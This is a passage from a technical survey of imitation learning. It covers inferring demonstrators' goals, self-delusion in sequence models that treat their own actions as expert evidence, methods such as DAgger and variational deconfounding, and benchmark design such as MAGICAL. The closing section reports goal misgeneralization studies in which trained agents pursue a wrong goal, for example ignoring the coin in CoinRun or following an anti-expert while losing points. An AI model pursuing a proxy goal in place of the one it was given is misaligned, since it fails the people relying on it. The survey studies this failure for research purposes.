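| 4 landmarks | 29.1 | −10.4 | −8.7 | 13.6 | 24.6 |
| 5 landmarks | 40.1 | −6.3 | −10.9 | 27.9 | 32.8 |
| Moving boxes | −67.6 | −200.0 | −65.6 | −68.3 | −68.2 |

IDIL did far better than the methods that don't model intentions on the landmark tasks, and labels helped most when there were four or five landmarks. In the box task, IQ-Learn matched the experts without representing intentions, so a high reward is poor evidence that a method has inferred the right intentions.

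Seo and Unhelkar also directly measured how often IDIL identified the current intention, but only for the version with labels. That version was right 93% of the time with three landmarks, 83% with five and 60% in the box task, where guessing would be right about 20% of the time. These intentions are steps towards an outcome that all the experts wanted, so the tests don't measure how well IDIL would separate people like Ines and Tom, who want different outcomes.

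### What the groups stand for

None of these training objectives refers to goals. Suppose half of the mug demonstrations are fast and half are slow, and speed is unrelated to the destination. A two-valued code that represents speed adds 0.69 to InfoGAIL's L term, the same amount as a code that represents the destination.

Methods that choose groups to best explain the demonstrated actions can separate demonstrations by speed instead of destination. Suppose a run has 100 steps, and knowing the speed raises the log probability of every action by 0.05, for a total of 5. Knowing the destination matters only in the last ten steps, where it adds 0.3 per step, for a total of 3. With two groups, the better fit separates fast runs from slow ones, and each group contains runs to both destinations.

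A method can also group the demonstrations by kitchen instead of by goal, because if people move differently in each kitchen, that grouping explains many of their actions. InfoGAIL avoids this mistake because it draws the code independently of the kitchen. But if every blue-counter demonstration ends at the dishwasher, the discriminator penalises movements towards the rack at a blue counter, so the code has to stand for something other than the destination, such as the path of the arm.

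Differences in skill are also easy to confuse with differences in goals. Beliaev, Shih and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, propose a method called ILEED for data where the developer knows who recorded each demonstration but not how good they were. For a choice between separate actions, it models demonstrator i as following

ρᵢ·π*(a | s) + (1 − ρᵢ)/|A|

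where π* is the best policy, |A| is the number of actions, and ρᵢ is the person's expertise, from 0 for random behaviour to 1 for perfect. Training estimates π* and the expertise values together.

Estimating each demonstrator's expertise works well when all the demonstrators have the same goal. Beliaev and colleagues divided chess players into five groups by rating, and their method, ILEED, estimated greater expertise for each higher-rated group. On a robot task of placing a nut on a rod, ILEED succeeded in 66.4% of trials on average across seven mixtures of human data, compared with 61.6% for the best ordinary imitation method.

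Suppose Ines always chooses the dishwasher and Tom always chooses the rack, and each gives the same number of demonstrations. ILEED can halve BC's log loss by modelling Ines as a perfect expert and Tom as acting at random. The learned policy then always goes to the dishwasher. ILEED could equally have treated Tom as the expert, and if one of them had given more demonstrations, the policy would ignore the other's goal. ILEED is therefore safe to use only among people who share a goal.

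### Recognising policies under shift

*Implicit Neural Representations of Individual Behavior* (Kang and Narasimhan, 2026) tests whether codes learned without labels can identify the policy behind a demonstration. A code might identify a policy by the states it usually visits or the actions it uses most, and then fail when those states or actions change. The paper's model, Behavioral INR, instead treats a policy as a function from states to actions. Each demonstration gets a code of 64 numbers that adjusts a shared network. To encode a new demonstration, the program keeps the network fixed and searches for the code that best reproduces the recorded actions.

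Kang and Narasimhan evaluated the codes by training a simple classifier to predict from them which policy or person had produced the data. They tested it on data from the same policies or people in different circumstances, such as Formula 1 drivers at Monaco when the training data came from other circuits.

| Whose behaviour | Behavioral INR | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Programs controlling a hopping robot, largest dataset | 100% | 76% |
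| Formula 1 drivers | 19% | 15% |
| People operating robot arms | 50% | 100% |
| Chess players | 50% | 70% |

Behavioral INR did best on the hopping robot and the racing data, though it identified few drivers correctly. Kang and Narasimhan think the other methods did better on the robot-arm and chess data because those data still contain shortcuts, such as people's favourite actions or repeated openings. On the hopping robot, the best alternative predicted actions more accurately than Behavioral INR, but its codes separated the policies less well. Low prediction error therefore doesn't show that the codes have separated the policies.

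Even a perfect score here would be a mixed result for a developer who wants to separate demonstrations by goal. All the racing drivers want to finish quickly, and the hopping programs are versions of a controller saved at different stages of training. Codes that identify the individual drivers and programs reflect style and skill, which the developer would want to ignore.

### Using labelled behaviour

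More unlabelled data can't fully solve this problem. *Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) cites a result by Armstrong and Mindermann that the same behaviour fits many combinations of what a person wants and how they pursue it. Preferring the simplest combination is not enough to find the right one.

Schwarzer and colleagues therefore train on behaviour whose rewards are known. One network turns a set of demonstrations into a description of the task, and a second uses that description to predict the reward of any state. Training minimises the squared difference between the predicted and true rewards. The method doesn't assume that people are good at the task, or even that they attempt it. In a simulated pick-and-place task, the demonstrator only reached towards the place where the object should go. A policy trained on the inferred reward moved the object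 82% of the way there on average, compared with 90% for a policy trained on the true reward. Ordinary imitation methods made no progress.

This takes many labels. The next table shows what fraction of the distance to the goal the policy covered when the demonstrations were misleading, with the arm circling a wrong position. Each labelled task came with 100 demonstrations.

| Labelled tasks | Labelled states per task | Reaching | Pick-and-place |
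|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 100 | 0.50 | 0.02 |
| 80 | 10,000 | 0.81 | 0.50 |
| 1,280 | 100 | 0.86 | 0.61 |
| 1,280 | 10,000 | 0.93 | 0.78 |

A variant called supervised goal inference predicts a description of the goal instead of the reward in each state. For the mugs, someone would only have to write down where the mug ends up in each labelled demonstration.

The guarantee for the reward method holds only if people behave the same way once the method is deployed as they did in the labelled data. The method could go wrong with a new user who has different habits. Labels also don't remove spurious cues such as the counter's colour.

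### Choosing the number of groups and checking them

A common way to choose the number of groups is to compare how well models with different numbers of groups predict held-out demonstrations. But prediction also improves when a new group captures a difference in style, so this tends to give more groups than there are goals. The Chinese restaurant process has a similar bias. With α = 1, the expected number of groups is about 5 for 100 demonstrations and 7 or 8 for 1,000 before any behaviour is taken into account, although a larger dataset needn't contain more goals. In Bighashdel and colleagues' tests with three true rewards, values of α between 0.5 and 1 worked best, while higher values produced too many intentions and lower values too few.

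It is easier to start with a few more groups than the expected number of goals and merge some later. If the labelled demonstrations in two groups all end at the rack, the groups are probably two ways of reaching it, and the developer can combine them and train again. If a group contains both destinations, the developer needs to split it. With InfoGAIL and similar methods, the developer should also track the error of the network that guesses the code. Hausman and colleagues warn that a high or rising error means the policy behaves the same way under different codes.

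The groups have no names, so the developer needs some labelled demonstrations to match the groups to goals and others to measure how often the match is right. Both sets should cover every combination of destination, kitchen and expert. In the earlier pooled data from Ines and Tom, the counter's colour matched the destination in 82% of runs. A grouping that followed only the colour would look 82% accurate on a random sample of those runs, but only 50% accurate on a balanced one. The developer should also check how well the groups match the kitchen, the expert and the speed. If they match any of these better than they match the destination, the method has found the wrong distinction.

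A small labelled set can reveal a bad grouping, but it can't establish that a grouping is very accurate. If 20 randomly chosen test demonstrations are all in the right group, the true accuracy could still be as low as 86% at the 95% confidence level. Ruling out an accuracy below 95% at the same confidence level takes 59 test demonstrations, all grouped correctly.

Finally, the developer should run the policy with each code in every kitchen and count where the mugs end up, because the policy may still use the counter's colour even if the recordings are grouped correctly.

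## Inferring a hidden goal while acting

Even if the demonstrations are sorted by goal, a robot whose user gives no instruction has to infer that user's goal during the run, from how people and objects respond to its actions. BC can fail badly at this, even when the policy is given the whole history of the run so that it can learn which responses go with which goal. It fails because the expert who chose the recorded actions knew the goal, and the robot doesn't.

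### Self-delusion

Suppose each household wants all of its mugs in one place. Half prefer the dishwasher and half prefer the rack. The company tells each expert the household's preference but doesn't record it, and the expert takes each mug to the preferred place with 90% probability. Now and then, somebody in the household nods or shakes their head at the choice, and this reaction is right 80% of the time.

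A sequence model is a network that predicts the next item in a sequence from all the earlier ones. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) analyses what happens when such a model learns from recordings like these and then acts by sampling from its own predictions. Before the first mug there is no evidence about the goal, so the model gives each destination a probability of one half. Suppose it samples the dishwasher. In the recordings, a first mug in the dishwasher meant a 90% chance that the household wanted the dishwasher, so the model now predicts as if that goal had a probability of 0.9. After a second mug in the dishwasher, that probability rises to 0.81/(0.81 + 0.01), or about 0.99. The paper calls this self-delusion. The model chose the first destination at random, so the robot has learned nothing about what the household wants.

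The correct calculation treats the robot's own actions as interventions, in the sense of the do(...) notation from the fork example. For a goal g, an action a and an observation o, the two ways of updating are

P(g | a, o) ∝ P(g) · P(a | g) · P(o | g, a)

P(g | do(a), o) ∝ P(g) · P(o | g, a)

where ∝ means "proportional to". The second formula leaves out P(a | g), the probability that an expert with goal g would have chosen the action. The table shows the resulting probability that the household wants the dishwasher.

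| Event | Own actions treated as an expert's | Own actions treated as interventions |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the run | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| The robot samples the dishwasher | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| It samples the dishwasher again | 0.99 | 0.50 |
| Somebody shakes their head | 0.95 | 0.20 |

Further reactions may not correct the mistake. Suppose the household wants mugs on the rack and somebody reacts to every mug, but the model is nearly certain that the goal is the dishwasher. The model copies the experts' 10% error rate, so it takes one mug in ten to the rack. On average, its own actions add 0.9 × ln 9 − 0.1 × ln 9 = 1.76 per mug to the log odds of the dishwasher. The reactions, which are right 80% of the time, subtract 0.8 × ln 4 − 0.2 × ln 4 = 0.83. The model therefore becomes more certain of the wrong goal while the household keeps objecting. If the reactions were right 95% of the time, they would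 subtract 2.65 and the model would recover. The two effects balance when the reactions are right 90% of the time, which is as often as the experts are.

Ortega and colleagues show the same pattern in a bandit problem, a game in which the player pulls one of several levers, or arms, each round. One of the five arms pays out with probability 0.75 and the others with probability 0.25. The expert knows the best arm and pulls it 60% of the time. In two of three sample runs of 20 rounds, a model that treated its own pulls as an expert's settled on a wrong arm. When the model treated its pulls as interventions, it ended up mostly pulling the best arm in all three runs.

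This looks like the copycat problem because the policy repeats its past actions, but a better network trained on more recordings does not help here. The model predicts the experts' actions correctly and errs only when its own actions replace theirs.

### Counterfactual and factual teaching

To compute the second formula directly, a developer needs a model of how each goal affects the observations. Ortega and colleagues propose a way to train a network to approximate the result without one:

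1. Draw a goal at random for each run and tell the expert, but not the network.
2. Let the network predict the expert's next action, sample its own action from that prediction, and carry it out.
3. Ask the expert what they would have done at this point. The loss is −log of the probability that the network gave to the expert's answer. Then discard the answer, so that the history contains only the network's own action.
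4. Let the environment respond, and train the network to predict the response with the same kind of loss.

Step 3 is counterfactual teaching, because the expert's answer is an action that nobody carries out. Step 4 is factual teaching. In the mug example, the network chooses where to put the first mug without knowing the household's goal. In training runs where it chooses the dishwasher, about half of the households want the dishwasher, so about half of the experts' answers for the second mug are "dishwasher", and the loss is lowest if the network predicts 50%. In the experts' own recordings, experts who put the first mug in the dishwasher put the second there too 82% of the time. If somebody shakes their head at the network's first choice, 26% of the answers are "dishwasher", so the network also learns how much weight to give the reaction.

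The procedure is similar to DAgger, and Ortega and colleagues discuss the relation. DAgger's advantage over BC normally shrinks as the learner predicts the expert more accurately, but with a hidden goal the expert's answers remain necessary, however good the network is. Getting these answers is practical when the expert is a program. In *PTLD* (2026), which trains robot hands to use touch, the student policy gathers experience in simulation and learns from an oracle that has access to the exact state of the object and its contacts.

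Self-delusion disappears if no hidden variable affects both the expert's actions and the observations. It also disappears if the observations identify the goal before the robot acts, as when a note on the dishwasher states the household's preference. The expert's choice then adds no information, and the two formulas agree. When the observations are very informative but not conclusive, Ortega and colleagues expect self-delusion to be negligible.

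The remedy also depends on knowing whether the robot's actions can change what the household wants. Some households may have no preference until the robot puts the first mug somewhere, and then want the rest to match. In that case the first action determines the goal, and the robot would be wrong to ignore it.

### When behavioural cloning catches up with the expert

A robot that doesn't know the goal at first must make some early mistakes, so it can't match the expert from the first step. In *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022) ask whether it can match the expert's average reward per step as the run gets longer. They compare off-policy methods such as BC, which learn only from recorded expert data, with on-policy methods, which also learn from the states the learner reaches.

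The bounds below on the long-run gap in average reward between the expert and the learned policy assume that the hidden context stays fixed during a run, that a long enough history reveals it, and that some policy the network can represent would eventually act like the expert. H is the most reward the expert can lose while recovering from one mistake.

| Method, with access to the history | Upper bound on the gap |
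|---|---|
| DAgger | H times the error that remains late in the run |
| Reward matching, as in GAIL | The error that remains late in the run |
| BC | The sum of the errors at all steps |

For the on-policy methods, early mistakes make up a smaller share of a run as it gets longer, so the gap goes to zero if the late error goes to zero. BC has no such guarantee because its error is measured only on expert histories.

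Swamy and colleagues use the example of a path along a cliff to prove that BC's weaker bound can't be improved in general. At step t, the learner steps off with probability 1/(t + 1) and then earns nothing for the rest of the run. By step 99, the chance of a new error has fallen to 1%, but so has the chance that the learner is still on the path. This example has no hidden context. Nobody can recover from the fall, so H is as large as the rest of the run, and DAgger's bound guarantees little either. The on-policy advantage depends on the robot being able to undo its mistakes, such as putting a mug on the wrong rack.

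BC can still match the expert if its total error is close to zero, or if the expert makes enough mistakes that the recordings include the situations the learner encounters. The bandit experiment shows how abruptly BC can stop matching the expert. In each run, one of five arms was correct. The learner never saw the reward, only an unreliable signal of whether the arm it chose was correct. Swamy and colleagues varied the error rates of the expert and the signal. Over 100 trials, they checked after 2,000 steps whether the learner had made more mistakes than the expert.

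The on-policy learner matched the expert everywhere except where the signal was wrong exactly half the time and so carried no information. The off-policy learner matched the expert in some regions and failed in others, with a sharp boundary between them. Where it failed, it kept pulling its first arm and was right in one run out of five. When the expert made more mistakes, the off-policy learner succeeded over a wider range of signal error rates. This fits the mug calculation, where the outcome flips once the reactions become more reliable than the experts.

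Both bandit learners calculated their beliefs with exact formulas that differed only in the factor P(a | g), so the experiment isolates the effect of self-delusion but doesn't show that trained networks suffer from it. Swamy and colleagues also trained networks on two simulated robots:

- HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner, had to run at a target speed drawn at random for each run. The expert knew the speed, while the learner only saw whether it was running too fast or too slowly.
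- Ant, a four-legged robot, also had a random target speed, which the learner received after 200 steps.

BC had 25 demonstrations, and the versions with history received the last five states and four actions. History lowered BC's average reward on both robots but did not lower DAgger's. With enough time, DAgger predicted the expert's actions better with history than without it. On Ant, every method's error fell when the target speed appeared, and the on-policy methods' error fell most.

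These results are weaker evidence of self-delusion than the bandit results. DAgger had 205 labelled runs on HalfCheetah and 250 on Ant by the end, so BC may have had too little data. A later team repeated the HalfCheetah test with unlimited demonstrations and found that BC did as well as DAgger. A gap appeared only after they made the speed signal random 20% of the time. The theory predicts this, because a reliable signal allows little self-delusion.

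### Estimating the hidden information

That later team was Vuorio, de Haan and colleagues (2022), in *Deconfounding Imitation Learning with Variational Inference*, who wanted to avoid self-delusion without asking the expert for more labels. Their method uses an inference model, which turns the history of a run into an estimate of what the expert knew, a dynamics model, which predicts the next state from the current state, the action and the estimate, and a policy that receives the current state and the estimate. Training repeats four steps:

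1. Run the current policy in the environment and save what happens. The policy doesn't know the hidden information, so its actions carry no evidence about it.
2. Train the inference and dynamics models on these runs, so that the estimate at each step helps to predict the next state. A penalty discourages the estimate from changing more than the new evidence justifies.
3. Apply the inference model to the stored expert demonstrations, which gives each of them an estimate of the hidden information.
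4. Train the policy on the demonstrations by BC, with the estimate as an extra input.

In use, the robot alternates between updating its estimate of the goal and acting on that estimate. Training the inference model on the robot's own runs prevents self-delusion, because the model has to infer the goal from how the environment responds. If it were trained on expert runs, it would learn to infer the goal from the actions, even when the robot chose them itself.

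Vuorio and colleagues first tested this on Ortega and colleagues' bandit, with runs of 100 steps. A network with memory trained by BC closely followed the first formula, so self-delusion does occur in trained networks. Their own method closely followed the second formula and approached the expert's behaviour during each run. They then used three control tasks, all with some added randomness. In a moon-landing game, the controls for the left and right engines were swapped in some runs. HalfCheetah had the noisy speed signal. Ant had to run to a hidden location, given only a noisy reading of the location's direction and distance.

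| Method | Result on the three control tasks |
|---|---|
| BC with memory | Far below a policy that received the hidden information |
| DAgger | Close to that policy on all three |
| Vuorio and colleagues' method | Equal to DAgger on two tasks and close on the third |
| GAIL | Better than BC on the moon lander, worse on the other two |

GAIL did poorly even though it collected four times as much data per update and Swamy and colleagues' theory covers methods of its kind. Vuorio and colleagues attribute its failure in the bandit to the reward, which a policy can always maximise by pulling the same arm every time, whereas the expert chose partly at random. They attribute its failure on the control tasks to the general difficulty of getting such training to work.

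The method needs stored demonstrations and an environment to practise in, but no reward and no further help from the expert. It also needs the hidden information to stay the same throughout a run and to affect what the robot observes. The second condition is hard to meet when the hidden information is a person's goal. If the robot practises in an empty kitchen, nothing it observes depends on whether the household prefers the rack, so the inference model will estimate something else, such as the weight of the mugs. The practice runs have to include people who react, or a good simulation of them. The demonstrations in these tests all came from trained programs that could produce as many as needed, so the results don't show how well the method works with a few hundred human demonstrations.

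Another option that doesn't need an expert is to train the model again on its own runs. Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*, using a simulated padlock with 15 switches. The correct setting of ten switches was always the same, while the other five changed from game to game, and only the experts knew them. After training on expert games, the model predicted that the lock would open once it had flipped the last switches, whatever settings it had chosen. They then trained it on its own games, with the failures marked as failures. The model made far fewer false predictions of success, and their measure of delusion fell from 1.39 to 0.18, but the share of games it solved rose only from 16% to 17%.

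### Learning from recordings alone

Ortega and colleagues called it an open problem to train an adaptive policy when only recordings of the expert remain. Suppose the network samples the action of putting a mug in the rack, but the recorded expert put it in the dishwasher. The recording doesn't show how the household would have reacted to the network's action. The developer can't continue with another recording in which the first mug went to the rack, because the household in that recording may have had a different preference. Even a dataset with every possible sequence wouldn't solve this problem.

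Vuorio and colleagues proved that recordings are enough under strong assumptions. The proof requires infinitely many demonstrations of infinite length, and in each one the expert must keep trying every action in every situation. Each recording then shows how its household reacts to both destinations. An expert who never makes a mistake doesn't try every action, and the recordings then contain no reactions to a wrong choice, so the 10% of mugs that went to the wrong place are useful data.

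Researchers are still working on how to learn from confounded recordings with no expert to ask and no environment to practise in. The thesis *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) devotes a chapter to this case.

### Experts who never have to search

Even an expert who answers every question may not teach the robot how to find out the goal. *RAIL* (Mammadov, Zuidberg Dos Martires and Stork, 2026) tested this on a nine-by-nine grid where an agent starts in the centre and must reach one of the four corners within 60 steps. The teacher, a program trained by reinforcement learning, knows the target corner, but the student sees only its own position and previous action.

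| Training method | Student's success rate |
|---|---|
| BC | 24% |
| DAgger | 38% |
| Reinforcement learning without a teacher | 100% |
| RAIL | 100% |

The teacher always walks straight to the target, so it never demonstrates a search. When the student is halfway to one corner, the teacher's advice points towards that corner in only about a quarter of the runs, so the student learns to waver between corners. RAIL retrains the teacher using only information the student also has, so the teacher has to learn to visit the corners in turn.

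This doesn't contradict Swamy and colleagues, because a student that can't remember which corners it has visited doesn't meet their conditions. Memory would help, but imitation can still be slow to uncover the hidden information. Vuorio and colleagues point out that a policy that acts correctly on its current belief may not be the one that identifies this information fastest. For example, such a policy might keep taking mugs to places where the household might want them instead of asking where they go.

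*Look Before You LEAP* (2026) describes a similar gap in vision-language models. The teacher receives an enlarged crop of the part of an image that contains the answer to a question. A student that imitates the teacher from the full image copies its behaviour without learning where to look.

RAIL needs a teacher that can be retrained, which rules out people. With human experts, a company can instead hide some information during recording, so that they have to explore. *Blindfolded Experts Generalize Better* (2025) reports that policies cloned from such experts coped better with unfamiliar tasks, in a maze game and in putting pegs into holes with a real robot. The company has to choose carefully what to hide, so that the experts need to explore but still know enough that their behaviour isn't nearly random. In the mug example, the company would stop telling experts the household's preference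 and record how they find it out, including any questions they ask.

### Choosing a method

The methods differ mainly in what they require during training.

| Method | Expert answers questions | Robot practises in the environment | Other requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual teaching (Ortega and colleagues), or DAgger with history (Swamy and colleagues) | Yes | Yes | The expert knows the goal of the current run |
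| Inference model (Vuorio and colleagues) | No | Yes | Stored demonstrations, and responses that depend on the goal |
| Inference model, recordings only (Vuorio and colleagues) | No | No | Recordings in which each expert tries everything |
| BC with history | No | No | Observations that outweigh the evidence in the expert's actions |

A developer can choose between them by going through these steps in order and stopping at the first one that applies:

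1. If users can state the goal before the robot has to choose, record it with each demonstration and give it to the policy. There is then nothing to infer.
2. If nothing that the robot observes depends on the goal, add something that does, such as a pause in which the robot points at the dishwasher and waits for a nod. Until then, no method can do better than guess. Once such a signal exists, continue with the next step.
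3. If the observations settle the goal before the first choice that depends on it, use BC with history.
4. If an expert who knows the goal can label the robot's own runs, use DAgger with history. If the robot needs to search or ask, also record experts who don't know the goal at the start.
5. If no expert is available but the robot can practise with people who react, or with a realistic simulation of them, use an inference model trained on the robot's own runs.
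6. If only recordings remain, try to label the goal of each run afterwards, for instance from where most of the mugs ended up. The developer can then count how households with each goal reacted to each destination and put those frequencies into the second formula. This works only if the recordings include some wrong choices under each goal.
7. If labelling is impossible too, use BC with history only when the reactions are clearly more reliable than the experts. Otherwise, collect new data.

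A simple test can reveal self-delusion before the robot goes into use. The developer makes the robot's first choice at random, withholds any reaction to it, and checks the probabilities the policy assigns to the options for the second choice. In the mug example, they should stay at 50%. If the probability of the destination chosen first rises towards 82%, the policy is treating its own action as if an expert had taken it.

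## Building a benchmark that changes one factor at a time

The test for self-delusion works because the developer changes only the robot's first choice and keeps everything else the same. The same principle can reveal whether a policy relies on a spurious cue. The developer keeps a cue paired with a goal in the demonstrations, separates them in the test, and counts how often the policy follows each. Demonstrations for a product should break such pairings, but those for a benchmark have to keep at least one so that there is a shortcut the policy could learn.

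### The procedure

For the robot that clears mugs, the steps are as follows:

1. State the intended goal as a rule for scoring the outcome. A run succeeds if the mug ends up, undamaged, at the destination on the button the user pressed. The rule has to give an answer in every test scene.
2. Check that people can infer the goal from the demonstrations. Show the recordings to people who don't know the goal, and ask them what the robot should do in each test scene. If they disagree, the demonstrations fit more than one goal, and a policy that picks a different one hasn't necessarily made a mistake.
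3. List the factors, meaning everything the robot can observe and everything that affects how objects move. Mark the ones that should change the action, such as the weight of the mug.
4. Choose which factors stay paired with the goal in training. Fix the others or vary them independently of the goal.
5. Break one pairing per test set, and keep one test set in which nothing changes.
6. Score goal-following and cue-following separately. For each test set, count the mugs that reach the requested destination, those that reach the destination that went with the cue, and those that reach neither.

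The safest design pairs only one cue with the goal at a time. Suppose the counter's colour, the camera height and the lighting all match the destination in training, and the policy picks the destination that at least two of them indicate. If the tester changes any one cue, the other two still indicate the right place, so the policy passes all three tests without using the button. It fails when two cues change together. The developer can train a separate policy for each cue, or add a test set that breaks all the pairings at once.

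### Two goals and two counters

In the earlier example with two buttons and two counters, the demonstrations show the dishwasher only at a blue counter and the rack only at a white one. The developer trains four policies on these matched combinations and tests each policy on all four combinations of button and counter. The scores in the table are invented. Each entry gives the percentages of mugs that reach the requested destination, the other destination, and neither.

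| Policy | Matched combinations | Dishwasher requested at the white counter | Rack requested at the blue counter |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 92 / 1 / 7 | 90 / 2 / 8 | 89 / 2 / 9 |
| B | 92 / 1 / 7 | 4 / 88 / 8 | 3 / 89 / 8 |
| C | 92 / 1 / 7 | 5 / 3 / 92 | 4 / 4 / 92 |
| D | 92 / 1 / 7 | 3 / 89 / 8 | 90 / 2 / 8 |

All four policies look the same in the matched combinations. In the mismatched ones, A follows the button, while B and C both succeed less than 6% of the time. B has learned a shortcut: it competently carries nearly every mug to the destination that went with the counter's colour. C has lost skill and rarely gets a mug to either place. More demonstrations of the mismatched combinations might help both, but C's developer should first find out why it drops mugs. One possible cause is that the reach from the blue counter to the rack is unfamiliar.

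D succeeds in about 47% of mismatched trials overall, as if it chose at random. But the separate columns show that it consistently goes to the rack if either the button or the counter indicates the rack. This rule fits every demonstration, and the developer would miss it if they averaged the two columns.

Xing and colleagues' swapped viewpoints follow the same design.

### MAGICAL

Toyer, Shah and colleagues (2020), in *The MAGICAL Benchmark for Robust Imitation*, built an early benchmark that changes one factor at a time. At the time, researchers usually tested imitation in the same setting as the demonstrations. MAGICAL's tasks take place in a flat simulated world, where a robot with a gripper can push blocks and drive over coloured regions. The blocks come in four shapes and four colours. A policy that does nothing scores 0, and a perfect demonstrator scores 1.

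| Task | What the robot has to do | Score |
|---|---|---|
| MoveToCorner | Push a block to the opposite corner | 1 near the corner, falling to 0 with distance |
| MoveToRegion | Drive into a coloured region and stay there | 1 or 0 |
| MatchRegions | Push all blocks of the region's colour into it, and no others | Share of the right blocks that are inside, times the share of blocks inside that are right |
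| MakeLine | Arrange all blocks in a line | 1 if all are in line, 0.5 if one is not, otherwise 0 |
| FindDupe | Find a copy of the block in the region and push it in | 0 without a copy and the original inside, otherwise the share of blocks inside that match |
| FixColour | Push out the one block whose colour differs from its region's | 1 or 0 |
| ClusterColour | Sort blocks into groups by colour | 0 if at most half are sorted, then rising to 1 |
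| ClusterShape | Sort blocks into groups by shape | As for ClusterColour |

In MatchRegions, for example, a robot that pushes one blue block and two of the three red blocks into a red region scores 2/3 × 2/3 = 0.44. All runs of a task have the same length, because stopping a run at success would reveal information about the goal.

Each task has one demonstration variant, a starting arrangement that is the same in every recording. The test variants then change it in different ways:

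- Jitter moves and turns the robot and the objects by up to 5% of the possible range.
- Layout places and turns them at random, and also changes the position and size of the regions.
- Colour gives the objects new colours.
- Shape gives the blocks new shapes.
- CountPlus changes the number of blocks, along with their shapes, colours and positions.
- Dynamics slightly changes friction and motor strength, which the robot can't see.
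- All combines every change that suits the task.

The colour variant can test opposite abilities, because the robot has to respond to the new colours in ClusterColour but ignore them in MoveToCorner. CountPlus doesn't isolate a single factor, so a low score there doesn't show that the number of blocks was the cause.

Toyer and colleagues left out variants that would make a goal ambiguous. In MoveToCorner, the block always starts near the bottom right corner and must be pushed to the top left. If it started at a random point, nobody could tell from the demonstrations whether to push it to the top left or to the opposite side of the workspace.

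They trained each method with five random seeds, using ten demonstrations per task, and ran every policy 100 times on each variant. The table gives average scores over all tasks that have the variant. In the rows marked "joint", one network learned all eight tasks together, with a separate final layer for each.

| Method | Demonstration setting | Jitter | Layout | Colour | Shape |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
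| BC | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.14 | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| BC, joint | 0.59 | 0.53 | 0.14 | 0.30 | 0.51 |
| GAIL | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.22 | 0.27 | 0.60 |
| GAIL, joint | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.16 | 0.11 | 0.28 |

GAIL did better than BC under new layouts and worse under new colours. Averaging the two variants would have given BC 0.265 and GAIL 0.245 and hidden this difference.

New layouts were the hardest of these changes. In FixColour, the robot drove along much the same forward arc wherever it started. Scores were close to zero on every task with a layout variant except MoveToRegion, so that easy task accounts for much of BC's 0.14. In MoveToRegion, the policy turned until the region was centred in its view and then drove forwards, which works from almost anywhere. This relied on the camera moving with the robot, and with a fixed camera BC's layout score fell to 0.04. Randomly shifting and rotating the training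 images raised BC's jitter score from 0.41 to 0.56, but its layout score only from 0.13 to 0.14.

When an object had a new colour, some robots froze and others moved in the wrong direction. MAGICAL doesn't score cue-following, so a robot that freezes and one that competently pushes the wrong block into a region can both get 0. Policies B and C from the invented example would be hard to tell apart on MAGICAL.

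Joint training exposed the network to more colours, but BC's colour score fell from 0.39 to 0.30. Toyer and colleagues suggest that the policy may have used colour to tell the tasks apart. Each task has its own starting arrangement and colours, so this would be a small version of the problem with pooled robot datasets. They didn't test this explanation, and they also think joint training may be a poor way to use data from other tasks.

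That drop of 0.09 is small next to the standard deviations of the two pooled colour scores (0.30 and 0.25), but most of that spread reflects differences in difficulty between tasks. Toyer and colleagues report that scores vary much less within a single task, so a developer should compare methods task by task. Using the same seeds for every method, as they did, also ensures that all methods learn from the same demonstrations.

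### Telling a wrong goal from a lost skill

Two reinforcement learning tests count these failures separately. In both, the agents learned from a reward that correctly specified the goal, so the tests are not imitation benchmarks.

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch et al., 2022) used CoinRun, a video game in which the agent starts on the left, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right end of the level, next to a wall. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level.

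The researchers counted a capability failure when the agent died or got stuck, and a goal failure when it reached the end but missed the coin. An agent that ignores the coin will still hit it by accident sometimes, so they also measured how often an agent passed through the position of an invisible coin. Agents trained with the coin always at the end missed a visible coin somewhat less often than this baseline predicts, so the coin still had a small influence on them. However, the researchers measured capability failures only in levels like those in training, so that count would not include any loss of skill caused by moving the coin.

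Placing the coin at random in 2% of training levels greatly reduced the goal failures. This agrees with the fork example, where a minority of exceptions is enough to favour the goal label. But the exceptions may need to differ clearly from the usual case. In a maze game where the target was always in the top right corner, Langosco and colleagues gradually enlarged the area in which it could appear, and the agent kept heading for the corner until the area was quite large.

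Several cues can also look like one. The coin was at the right-hand end and beside a wall, so the agent might have learned "move right" or "go to the wall". It took further experiments to show that "move right" was the better description.

Langosco and colleagues also give a formal version of the distinction. For a run τ, they compare

p_agent(τ) = Σ_R p(τ | R)·η(R)

p_device(τ) = Σ_d p(τ | d)·η(d)

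where R is a reward that the policy might be pursuing, d is a fixed rule that it might be following without pursuing anything, and η gives the probability of each before seeing the run. A policy has learned the wrong goal if it earns little reward in the test and p_agent is larger than p_device on average. If the robot carries a mug straight to the wrong destination, a reward for that destination explains the run well. If the robot freezes, no plausible reward does. The answer depends on which rewards and rules the tester considers, and on how probable they are at the outset.

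In the other test, from *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022), an agent had to visit coloured spheres in an order that changed every time. In training, it was sometimes paired with an expert program that visited the spheres in the correct order, and it learned to follow this partner. The researchers then replaced the expert with an "anti-expert" that visited the spheres in an incorrect order. The agent could see that it was losing points, but it kept following its partner. Ideally, it would have noticed the first penalty and started to explore on its own.

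For comparison, the researchers turned the agent's view upside down. The agent then got stuck near the top of the map, which is a loss of skill. The reward here distinguishes this failure from following the anti-expert, which leads to a large negative total, while an agent that does nothing or acts at random usually gets 0 or 1. The anti-expert test is closer to imitation from experts with different goals, because the agent copied its partner without checking that they shared a goal.

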